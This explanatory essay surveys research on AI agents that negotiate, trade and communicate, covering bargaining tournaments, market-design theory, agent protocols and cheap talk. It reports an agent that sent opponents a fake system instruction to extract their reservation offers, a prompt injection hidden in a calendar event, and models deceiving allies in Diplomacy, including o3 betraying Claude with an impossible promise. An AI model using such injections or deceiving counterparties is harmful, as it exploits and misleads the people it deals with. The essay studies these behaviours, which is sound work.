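One of the agents that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection. According to MIT Sloan, it sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction asking for three offers, from the opening offer to the best and final one. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". Many opponents answered honestly. If an opponent later proposed something worse than its best revealed offer, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that, a question borrowed from the negotiation trainer Chris Voss.

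A person who received such a note would almost certainly be suspicious. A language model is easier to fool because its owner's instructions and its opponent's messages both reach it as text. Negotiation research gave no reason to expect this weakness, but it was a better guide to what followed. Opponents rated Inject+Voss in the bottom 12 per cent of agents for the impression it left, much as people resent a negotiator who exploits them. These ratings counted towards the competition's final ranking and lowered the agent's place. A real buyer who never expects to meet the seller again might not care about leaving a bad impression.

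The overall winner, "NegoMate", used chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before it answered. Following its instructions, it analysed its role, ranked the issues and decided when to walk away. Human negotiation courses recommend this kind of preparation, so the theory was right about what works. NegoMate was unusually consistent, preparing this thoroughly for nearly 400 negotiations, which no person would have had the time or energy to do.

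### Five models with the same instructions

In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) appear to describe the same tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. It reversed the design of MIT's competition by keeping the instructions the same and varying the models.

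Each of the five models played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 600 goods. A worthwhile deal was possible for 400 of the goods. For the other 200, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the right outcome was no deal. The seller posted a price first, and the two agents then had up to ten rounds. They made binding offers through a separate tool, so a price mentioned in conversation couldn't be mistaken for an offer. The table shows each model's share of the gains from trade when a worthwhile deal was possible and the agents reached one.

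| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24.3% | 57.6% |

On a deal with $100 of gains, a buyer with o3 would have kept about $47 and a buyer with Gemini 2.5 Flash about $24. Sellers did better than buyers overall, taking about 63 per cent of the gains on average. This is more than the 52.6 per cent that Rubinstein's formula gives the first proposer at *d* = 0.9, though the parties in his model know each other's limits and these agents did not. Anchoring on the listing price could explain part of the difference.

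Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success as a seller to a high opening price followed by quick concessions. On average, it first asked for 3.04 times its reservation price, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. Each round, it then cut the gap between its asking price and its reservation price by about 55 per cent. With a reservation price of $100, it would open at $304, then drop to about $192 and then $141. This let it discover how much each buyer would pay. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model.

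Research on anchoring suggests that a high opening should bring a better price but also more failed deals. Yet o3 closed 95.6 per cent of possible sales as a seller, more than any other model. Perhaps high openings put off the AI buyers less than they do people, or perhaps the buyers stayed because o3 lowered its price so quickly. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and stopped soonest, and it paid the most and closed the fewest deals. Similarly, a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations between people found that more patient buyers got lower prices.

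But the agents hadn't discovered these tactics themselves. Their instructions recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions, as a human expert might, so the results partly show which models were best at following that advice. We also can't be sure that high opening prices caused o3's success, because there were only five models and they differed in many other ways. All five date from 2025 and have since been replaced, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest.

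The later tournaments also suggest that warmth may help agents less than it did in the MIT competition. MIT's agents reached agreement in only 63 to 75 per cent of negotiations, depending on the scenario, so a friendly tone could lead to many more deals. In the Yale tournament, agents closed between 86 and 98 per cent of possible deals. If nearly every negotiation succeeds anyway, warmth can add few deals but still leads to worse terms. The tasks were different, though, and nobody has repeated the MIT competition with current models.

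### How rationally the agents bargained

In 2026, Liang and Xu ran the most thorough test of whether agents bargain rationally. They compared agents' behaviour with an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. In their scenario, a supplier and a retailer negotiate a quantity and a total payment, and only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

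The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and secured 95.4 per cent of the possible value, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, where the equilibrium takes 1.25. The experiment's penalty for delay reduced the value they kept to 66 per cent of what was possible, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium. Two extra rounds between agents may take less than a minute, so the delay matters in practice only when somebody has to approve each offer or the goods lose value quickly.

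Accepting a contract that loses money is a more serious failure. The weakest models did this in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions to reject such offers. The middle group did so in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest models never did. In the Yale tournament, GPT-4.1 sellers accepted a loss in 11.5 per cent of negotiations with o3 buyers where no worthwhile deal existed. A company that uses a weaker model could prevent most of these losses by having an ordinary program check the profit before the agent signs.

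The division of the gains was harder to explain. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the other companies' models. Project Deal's finding that a stronger model gets its owner better prices may hold among models from one company, but an equally capable model from another company can still accept lower prices when it sells. Negotiation research gives no way to predict this from a model's general ability.

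Smaller studies have found other departures from rational play. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents worked out what the other side cared about but often gave it up without getting anything in return. Their final agreements depended more on the opening offers than on what either side valued. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that the less informed party did better, the opposite of what game theory predicts.

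Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) report similarly mixed results in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, which put two models into an auction designed to make honest bids the best strategy. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other usually came close, but bid its exact value in only 3.3 per cent of them. The item still always went to the agent that valued it most, so the small errors did not reduce efficiency.

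People fall short of the equilibrium too, so these failures don't mean a person would have done better. *PieArena* (2026) used 167 human negotiation sessions at a business school and over 25,000 sessions between models, and found that the best agents negotiate at the level of MBA students.

### A law of bargaining, or a habit learned from people

When a prediction about people also comes true for AI agents, the result may follow from the structure of bargaining, and so apply to anyone with a limit on what they will accept and an alternative to making a deal. Or the models may have learned from human writing to react as people do.

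The advantages of patience and a good outside option look like general laws. Rubinstein's argument depends only on payoffs, not on human psychology. The agents in Liang and Xu's study did not follow the equilibrium closely, but the patience settings still strongly affected what each agent got.

The effect of warmth looks more like something learned. An agent that cared only about its payoff would accept any deal better than its outside option, however rude the other side was. If agents abandon good deals because of someone's tone, they are probably copying people. The ratings in the MIT study support this. A model read transcripts and judged how each negotiator would have felt, and its scores correlated at 0.58 with the scores people had actually given. Telling an agent to pretend it has never learned about negotiation doesn't remove anything from its training. Another possible explanation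 is that ruthless agents also made worse offers, giving their opponents good reason to leave.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the offers the same and changing only the tone of the messages. In a related test, Liang and Xu removed conversation and let agents exchange only numbers. The buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent for GPT-5-mini but fell for some of Google's models. So words influenced the agents, even though they didn't change what any deal was worth.

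Imitation doesn't explain everything either. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with four models in a negotiation where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 would suit both sides. When they exchanged only offers, people reliably settled near the midpoint of $230,000, while every model playing the buyer opened at $225,000. The models also adapted less than people did when one side had more power. If models simply copied human bargaining, the three companies' models should have divided the gains similarly, since they presumably learned from much of the same text.

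Many of these differences probably come from what developers do after that initial training. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models on examples of another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error brought back the deals but lost some of that increase. So a developer can make an agent tougher or softer without changing the market. A good outside option should remain valuable after such changes, but researchers will need to retest the effects of warmth and anchoring as new models appear.

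## An experiment on how much agents should know about each other

In most bargaining tournaments, each agent keeps its reservation price secret. A marketplace for AI agents could instead reveal each agent's reservation price to the other side, or only hint at it. Economists call choices about what each party learns information design. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested several of these choices on ten language models. More information sometimes helped the agents and sometimes made them much worse at trading. Theory built for human markets explains only part of the difference.

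### Why secret limits cost some good deals

Suppose a seller has a cost *c* and a buyer has a value *v*, and each knows only their own number. A sale is worthwhile whenever *v* is higher than *c*. Ideally, the rules of bargaining would complete every worthwhile sale and no others, never make either side expect to lose by taking part, and need no outside money. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rules can do all of this under three conditions:

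- The cost and the value are independent of each other, and each side knows how likely the other's possible numbers are.
- Every number within each side's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so neither side can take a worthwhile sale for granted.
- Both sides care only about their expected gain in money, and pursue it as well as the rules allow.

The theorem can fail if only a few costs and values are possible. Suppose the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, with equal chances. At a fixed price of $2, which either side can refuse, every worthwhile sale then happens. But if the amounts in between are also possible, a seller with a cost of $2.20 will refuse that price and miss a worthwhile sale to a buyer with a value of $2.80.

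The underlying difficulty is that someone has to pay for the incentive to be honest. A broker could make honesty the best policy by charging the buyer the seller's stated cost and paying the seller the buyer's stated value, because neither side could then improve its own price by lying. But if the buyer's value is $80 and the seller's cost is $40, the broker would collect $40 and pay out $80, for a loss of $40 that equals the entire gain from the sale.

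Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how much is lost without a subsidy when *v* and *c* are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. A positive gain *d* = *v* − *c* then has probability density 1 − *d*. The average possible gain, counting pairs with no worthwhile sale as zero, is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The best achievable rules allow a sale only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. Integrating from 1/4 instead of 0 gives 9/64, so these rules achieve 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the possible gains. They prevent the least valuable 7 in every 16 worthwhile sales.

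A simple game reaches this limit. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. If the seller's cost and the buyer's value can each be anywhere from $0 to $100, then in equilibrium the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus $8.33. With a cost of $40 and a value of $60, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer bids $48.33, so they miss a trade that would have gained them $20 in total. Two agents that named their true limits would have traded at $50, but the seller could then have done better by asking for more, or the buyer by bidding less.

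Later research found conditions that weaken or remove the limit. In *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) showed that some markets lose less of the possible gains from trade as the number of traders grows. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia showed that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough. An agent instructed to maximise its expected profit is closer than most people to the original assumption of risk neutrality.

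### Why disclosure can help or hurt

If both sides know that the value is $60 and the cost is $40, neither can pretend otherwise, so the obstacle in the theorem disappears. More information also can't hurt someone who decides alone and reasons well, because they can ignore it. In a market, though, other people also respond to the information.

Economists have known for half a century that revealing information before people trade can leave everyone worse off. Suppose one farmer's land does well in wet years and another's in dry years. Before the season, they can insure each other by agreeing to share their harvests. If somebody announces the weather before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. The announcement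 would be more useful if the farmers could still change what they planted, as Hirshleifer acknowledged.

In bargaining, disclosure can hurt for a different reason. Suppose the buyer and seller in the price-naming game both know that the value is $80 and the cost is $40. If both name $50, neither can gain by naming another price, and the same is true of $70. There are many such equilibria, and neither side can tell from the limits alone which one the other has in mind. If the buyer names $50 and the seller names $70, they miss a sale that would have gained them $40 in total. People often avoid this by splitting the difference, but the theory doesn't guarantee that language models will.

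### Three markets and three levels of information

Erdogan and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in most tests each model dealt with copies of itself. They told every agent to maximise its own gains, kept the markets and rules fixed, and changed only what each agent learned at the start.

| | Trading goods | Bargaining over a price | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
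| Participants | Two agents with different stocks of two goods | One buyer and one seller | Three buyers and three sellers |
| Tests for each model and level of information | 90 markets | 15 pairs of cost and value, with the buyer starting once and the seller once | 30 markets |
| Least information | Own values | Own limit | Own limit |
| Coarse information adds | Which good the other agent prefers | Confirmation that a worthwhile price exists | The ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost |
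| Full information adds | The other agent's exact values | The other agent's exact limit | Everyone's exact limits |

The trading agents could exchange up to eight messages. In bargaining, the limit was two, four or six, and the last message could only accept or reject an offer.

A double auction is a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices, as on a stock exchange. In this version, everyone named one price at the same time and could not revise it. The auction then paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

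For trading and auctions, the researchers measured the share of the possible gains that the agents secured. That wouldn't work for bargaining, where any agreed price creates the same total gain, so they used a score that also rewards an even split:

score = 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

Here *p* is the agreed price. With *v* = 80 and *c* = 40, a price of 60 gives each side 20, and the score is 4 × 20 × 20 / 1,600 = 1. A price of 75 gives the buyer 5 and the seller 35, and the score drops to 4 × 5 × 35 / 1,600 = 0.44. Failing to agree scores zero. A seller's principal would prefer 75 to 60, so the score reflects what a market designer might want, which may differ from what either principal wants.

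### The same information had opposite effects

The table shows how results for five of the ten models changed when they were given full instead of coarse information. The bargaining scores are for negotiations of up to six messages.

| Model | Trading: share of possible gains | Bargaining: score | Auction: share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% → 90.8% | 0.71 → 0.83 | Fell |
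| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% → 88.4% | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9% → 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% → 85.6% | Rose | 93.6% → 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fell | Rose | 94.6% → 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4% → 62.1% |

In trading, the company that made a model was a poor predictor of whether full information would help it. GPT-6 Sol secured a smaller share of the possible gains under full information, while the share for GPT-6 Luna, also from OpenAI, rose from 68.9 to 79.0 per cent. A model's performance with coarse information seems to be a better predictor. GPT-6 Sol already secured nearly all the possible gains when it knew only which good the other agent preferred, so exact values could hardly help it find a better trade. Claude Sonnet 5 missed more than a quarter of the gains with coarse information, which left it more room to improve.

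A harder version of the trading test supports this explanation. With ten goods instead of two, agents had far more possible exchanges to consider, and a ranking no longer gave them enough information. Full information increased nine models' gains and barely changed GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-5.1's gains, which had fallen in the simple markets, rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent. This test used only 12 markets of each size, based on six original ones, but the pattern was very consistent.

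### Better knowledge of how much to take

An agent that knows the other's exact values can also work out how much it can demand. Suppose agent A has two apples and a pear, and agent B has an apple and two pears. A values each apple at 20 and each pear at 80, while B values each apple at 80 and each pear at 20. If A trades its two apples for B's two pears, each gains 120, and their combined gain of 240 is the largest possible.

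A could instead offer one apple for two pears. A would then gain 140 and B only 40, for a total of 180. Erdogan and colleagues call this an extractive counteroffer, meaning one that increases the proposer's gain but reduces the total compared with the other side's previous offer. B should still accept it if the alternative is no deal. A needs full information to know whether B would give up two pears for one apple, because with coarse information A knows only that B prefers apples.

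Several models made more extractive counteroffers under full information. In markets where B had more opportunity than A to make them, the average for GPT-6 Sol agents rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1 per cent of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5 per cent. GPT-6 Luna agents also made more of these offers, but they still had higher total gains because they found better trades.

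The trading agents had instructions to maximise their own utility and not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable, which encouraged this behaviour. A human negotiator with the same instructions might have done the same. The experiment therefore shows the effect of full information on agents that are trying to win, and an owner who asked for a fair deal might see a different result.

### Good deals that agents found and lost

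The researchers also compared the best trade the agents proposed with the one they completed. If A and B discussed the two-for-two swap but settled on one apple for two pears, they would have found 100 per cent of the possible gains and secured 75 per cent. The 25-point gap would come from failing to complete the best deal they had found.

In the auctions, almost all the losses came from pairs that failed to trade after the auction had matched them. The auction consistently paired buyers and sellers who could have secured over 99 per cent of the possible gains between them. But under full information, every model asked for prices further above its costs when selling, and every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below its values when buying. Many of those pairs then failed to trade. Full information lowered total gains for nine of the ten models. The losses were greatest where even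 the least valuable worthwhile sale offered a large gain, which left the most room for buyers and sellers to name incompatible prices.

In bargaining, the problem was usually a lopsided deal. Under full information, Grok 4.7 agents reached a deal in every six-message negotiation, up from 80 per cent, but the average score of their deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, which is what a split of about 96 to 4 would score. The agents had often proposed much fairer prices earlier in the negotiation.

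Who spoke first mattered a great deal. With a limit of two messages, the first agent makes an offer and the second can only accept or reject it. GPT-5.1 sellers with full information got 97.3 per cent of the gains when they spoke first and 0.4 per cent when they responded. Game theory predicts almost exactly this, because the responder does better by accepting any gain than by getting nothing. But experimenters since Werner Güth and colleagues in 1982 have found that people often reject very small shares.

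The same theory predicts the results much less well with six messages. The agent that starts also makes the last offer, on the fifth message, and waiting doesn't reduce the gains, so it should still be able to take nearly everything. Grok 4.7 sellers did get 98.7 per cent when they started. But Claude Opus 5.5's score among completed deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six, so its agents mostly shared the gains fairly evenly when they had more messages.

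Having more information than the other side didn't always help either. An informed agent that spoke second sometimes got less than its uninformed opponent.

### Different models and mediators

In a real market, an agent will often face a different model, so Erdogan and colleagues tested four of their models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash) against each other. In auctions, full information reduced the gains of all six pairings, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In trading, the pair of Sonnet and Grok gained 10.8 to 23.8 points, depending on the type of market, while the pair of GPT-5.1 and Gemini lost 9.6 points whenever one side had more opportunity to extract gains.

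Most of these results resemble those from models paired with their own copies, but Gemini's auctions are an exception. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model that did better under full information when it traded with itself, yet all three of its pairings with other models did worse under that rule. A developer who tested Gemini only against itself would therefore have chosen the wrong rule for trading with other models.

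Agents that start with little information about each other can partly make up for it by talking longer. Extending trading negotiations from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 points when agents started with the least information, but by only 2.8 points when they started with full information. In the longer negotiations, agents could ask each other what they wanted, although they didn't always answer truthfully.

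A mediator can use exact values without giving them to the negotiators. In another test, a third copy of the model proposed one trade to maximise the total gains, and the two agents could each accept or reject it. With full information, the mediator secured nearly all the possible gains. With less information, direct negotiation worked better, because the agents could learn from each other while the mediator had to guess. The test covered four models and 30 markets, but it changed the goal and the procedure as well as who held the information, so it can't show which of these made the difference.

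The mediator's interests also matter. Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a broker who controls all trade between a buyer and seller and wants to maximise profit. With values and costs from 0 to 1, this broker allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2, twice the margin required by the best rules without a broker. The total gains fall to half of what is possible, and the broker keeps half of those. The mediator in the experiment did not seek profit, but one run by a company that charges commission might.

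### How people do in double auctions

Human traders manage well without knowing each other's price limits, if they can learn from repeated trading. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, gave each participant a card with a private price limit and let them call out bids and offers. In the first test, no participant knew that supply and demand balanced at $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth, and the typical distance of prices from $2.00 shrank from 11.8 to 3.5 per cent.

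Researchers have also tried telling people everyone's values and costs. Kimbrough and Smyth (2018), in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, note that prices no longer settled reliably in four of Smith's early experiments of this kind. In these markets, one side stood to get all the gains at the competitive price, and Smith thought that sellers who could see this were holding out for more. This looks much like what happened to the AI agents. But in Kimbrough and Smyth's own experiments, prices usually settled despite full information, unless traders had enough market power to gain by withholding goods.

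Repetition could explain the difference. A person who asks too much and sells nothing can lower the price a minute later, while Erdogan and colleagues' agents had only one chance. But AI agents don't necessarily benefit from repetition as people do. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's experiment with three models that knew only their own limits. GPT-5.4 agents secured between 36 and 67 per cent of the possible gains in each round because they kept improving their offers by one cent until time ran out. GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily and reached 91 per cent by the fifth round, though its prices were still about three times as far from equilibrium as those of Smith's participants.

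More time might have helped GPT-5.4, since each round ended after 300 turns. The auction's rules matter too. Gemini 3.1 Pro secured between 58 and 83 per cent here, compared with 97 per cent in Erdogan and colleagues' single-round auctions with coarse information.

These failures don't seem to come from a lack of intelligence. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that bid at random. As long as the programs could not trade at a loss, they secured close to 100 per cent of the possible gains. Gode and Sunder credited the rules of the auction, but in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object that refusing a loss is a trader's choice, not a rule of the auction, and that prices in these markets never settled as they do with people. The random programs could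 also keep bidding until they found a partner. But they never held out for a better price, whereas GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 did and lost many sales as a result.

### Choosing a rule for a market

Theory predicted that disclosure could reduce total gains, and that an agent making a take-it-or-leave-it offer would use exact information to claim nearly everything. It could not predict which models would lose, because the price-naming game has many equilibria, and which one agents reach, if any, depends on tendencies that differ between models. An operator would have to test a disclosure rule on the models that use the market, in the combinations in which they meet, and repeat the tests when new models arrive. Erdogan and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort, and the same models might bargain differently at a higher setting.

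For simple trades, a sensible starting point seems to be telling agents only what they need to find a good deal. In bargaining, that could mean telling them that a worthwhile price exists without revealing either side's limit. This may not be enough when the possible gain is small, since full information helped every mixed pairing reach better results in those cases.

Any such rule also needs accurate information to disclose. In the experiment, the researchers chose the values and costs, so every hint was true. A real marketplace would have to ask the agents or their principals, and a seller who expects the buyer to see its cost has a reason to overstate it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to asking for this information as well as to the bargaining that follows, so an operator can't get honest answers from self-interested traders just by asking.

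## Whether an agent should believe what another agent says

Like the operator of a marketplace, a trader's agent can't count on honest answers from the other side. Suppose a dealer's agent tells a buyer's agent that a sedan has had no accidents. The message might not arrive, which is a failure of transport. It might mean different things to the two agents, which is a failure of shared meaning, for example if the dealer's agent counts only accidents that led to an insurance claim. Or the buyer's agent might understand the message but have no good reason to believe it, which is a failure of credibility.

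Asking a question often clears up a misunderstanding about what someone means. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who wants a flight to Springfield and a travel agent who asks whether that means Illinois or Massachusetts. Asking is less useful for judging whether someone is telling the truth, because a car dealer who has lied about an accident can repeat the lie.

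### Languages that assumed sincerity

Around 1990, a US research programme called the Knowledge Sharing Effort tried to let databases and expert systems from different teams exchange knowledge. As Botti recounts, the programme concluded that agents needed one shared language for the form of a statement, another for its vocabulary and a third for the exchange itself. The third was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML).

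KQML's designers borrowed the philosophical idea of a speech act, in which speaking is a way of doing something, such as asking or promising. Every message has a label for the kind of act it performs, separate from its content. Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* gives an example in which one agent sends an "ask-one" message about the price of IBM shares, and a stock server replies with a "tell" message giving the price as 114. Both messages also name the vocabulary they use, so that "price" has the same meaning for both programs.

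KQML at first had only informal definitions. Labrou and Finin later defined "tell" by what the two agents believe and want. Before agent A tells B something, A must believe it and know that B wants to know it. Afterwards, B knows that A believes it.

FIPA-ACL, a rival language from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defines "inform" similarly (FIPA, 2002). The sender must believe the statement, want the receiver to believe it too, and not already think that the receiver knows whether it is true. Whether the receiver then believes the statement depends on how much it trusts the sender. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but leaves such cases outside the standard. These cases are common in bargaining. A buyer's agent breaks the rule for "inform" if it gives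 its limit as $32,000 when it could pay $35,000.

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected that nobody can check such a rule. If an agent reports rain on a dry day, it may have lied or had a faulty sensor, and only the lie would break the rule. An outsider usually can't tell which happened, because programs store information in many different ways and few have a list of beliefs to inspect. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* argues that outsiders have no uniform way to determine the beliefs of agents from different makers.

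Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. If a seller's agent quotes $33,000 until Friday, it commits the seller to that price, whatever the agent "believes". Anyone with the message log can check whether the seller kept to it. This works well for promises but less well for statements about the past. A dealer's claim that a car has had no accidents becomes a checkable commitment only if the dealer also promises something like a refund should the claim turn out to be false, as in a warranty.

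Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, blames the failure of these languages on their untestable meanings, elaborate vocabularies and poor fit with the web. Labrou and Finin report that people who built agent systems were least concerned about formal meaning, which gives some reason to doubt that untestable meanings mattered so much.

### What the current protocols settle

Agents now connect to tools and data mainly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and to other agents mainly through Agent2Agent (A2A). Google launched A2A in April 2025, and IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August. The first stable version of A2A followed in March 2026. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and Huawei's phone assistant uses it to hand tasks to agents inside apps.

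An A2A agent publishes a card that lists its skills and its network address. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and follows its progress. Cards can carry a cryptographic signature, which helps against an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the address. But *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) points out that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card. The agent reading the card still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it, because dishonest organisations can sign cards too.

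The protocols do less to ensure that agents mean the same thing by the same words. A skill on an A2A card has a name, tags and examples, but no agreed definition. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a correctly formatted request to book a flight to "New York", which the receiving model still has to interpret. Language models are far better at this than the software of the 1990s and can ask in ordinary words when they are unsure, but the protocols mostly leave it to them to do so.

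Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols and found that most handle transport and message formats well, but few help agents clarify or verify what they mean. They credit A2A with explicit support for clarification and partial support for verification, and MCP with support for neither. This seems to underrate MCP slightly. In the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool can stop to ask for a missing detail or a confirmation, and the agent then repeats its request with the answer attached. A booking tool could use this to find out which Springfield the client wants.

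The protocols barely address whether a message is credible. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a principle of "opaque execution", under which agents can work together without sharing their thoughts or plans. This protects trade secrets and reservation prices, but it also prevents a receiver from checking a claim against the sender's reasoning. Albayaydh and Zhao found that security research on A2A had concentrated on who is speaking, and they knew of no work that checked whether the content of a negotiation made strategic sense.

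The Model Context Protocol lets the makers of tools label them, for instance as "read-only", which raises the question of whether an agent should believe the labels. An agent might run a read-only tool without asking its user first, but a dishonest maker could put that label on a tool that deletes files. In a March post on tool labels, the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) therefore distinguish a hint, which can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, from a contract, which something has to enforce. If safety depends on a tool not deleting files, the user's own system should block deletion.

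A message can also carry a prompt injection, as Inject+Voss's did in the MIT competition. The same post describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar event's description. An agent that could both read the calendar and run code was vulnerable.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, commits nobody to anything and can't be checked when it arrives. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such messages can convey when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's.

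Suppose a garage's agent inspects a car and learns how much work it needs, a number *s* equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. It sends a message to the owner's agent, which then orders an amount of work *a*. The owner wants exactly the work the car needs, so its loss is (*a* − *s*)². The garage wants 0.1 more than that, so its loss is (*a* − *s* − 0.1)². Both sides know the garage's bias of 0.1.

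The garage can't credibly report the exact number. If the owner's agent believed every report, the garage's agent would add 0.1. If the owner's agent then subtracted 0.1, the garage's agent would add 0.2, and so on.

A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the garage's agent reports "minor" when *s* is below some cut-off *x* and "major" when it is above. The owner's agent does best to order the average of each range, which is *x*/2 after "minor" and (1 + *x*)/2 after "major". For the garage to have no reason to lie on either side of the cut-off, it must be indifferent between the two orders when *s* is exactly *x*. Its ideal amount at that point, *x* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

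*x* + 0.1 = ½[*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = *x*/2 + 1/4

This gives *x* = 0.3. The owner's agent orders 0.15 when told "minor" and 0.65 when told "major". If the car needs 0.25, the garage would prefer 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the garage's agent honestly reports "minor".

A third report, such as "moderate", would break this equilibrium. In any equilibrium, the values of *s* that lead to the same order form a continuous range, because the garage wants more work when the car needs more. If a cut-off *y* has a range of length *L* below it and one of length *M* above it, the owner's agent orders *y* − *L*/2 or *y* + *M*/2, and the midpoint of these orders is *y* + (*M* − *L*)/4. Setting this equal to *y* + 0.1 gives *M* = *L* + 0.4, so each range must be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only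 1 long. The most informative equilibrium therefore has two reports, with the cut-off at 0.3.

Even these two reports reduce the owner's average loss from 0.083 with no message to 0.031. The garage is also worse off for its lack of credibility, since its average loss is 0.041 but would be only 0.01 if it could prove the exact number. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no message can be useful. Whatever the bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the owner's agent ignores every message, so the garage's agent has no reason to send a useful one.

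People tend to be more honest than this model predicts. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang found in 2006 that senders in laboratory versions of the game revealed more than the model predicts, and that receivers also trusted them more than it predicts. AI agents could also be more honest than the model predicts if their developers train them to be. But a listener can make use of another agent's honesty only if it can recognise it, and a dishonest agent would also claim to be honest.

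The board game Diplomacy has long served as a test of promises that the rules don't enforce. Seven players command the European powers of the early twentieth century, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In 2022, Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 online games against people and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one. Its designers tied its messages to the moves it was planning, so it generally meant its promises when it made them, but it could change its plans later. But Peter Park and colleagues later pointed to a game in which Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England to help defend it. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that Cicero won mainly through strategy and was weaker than people at deception and persuasion. Newer models were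 better at lying, and when Alex Duffy and colleagues set general-purpose language models against each other in 2025, OpenAI's o3 won games by betraying its allies. It persuaded Claude Opus 4, which was reluctant to lie, to join an alliance by promising a four-way draw, which the trial's format didn't allow, and then eliminated Claude.

### A liar among four scouts

Anthropic tested whether its models would notice a liar without being warned. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts. Each scout reported on part of the world, and one lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Because the scouts' areas overlapped, a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

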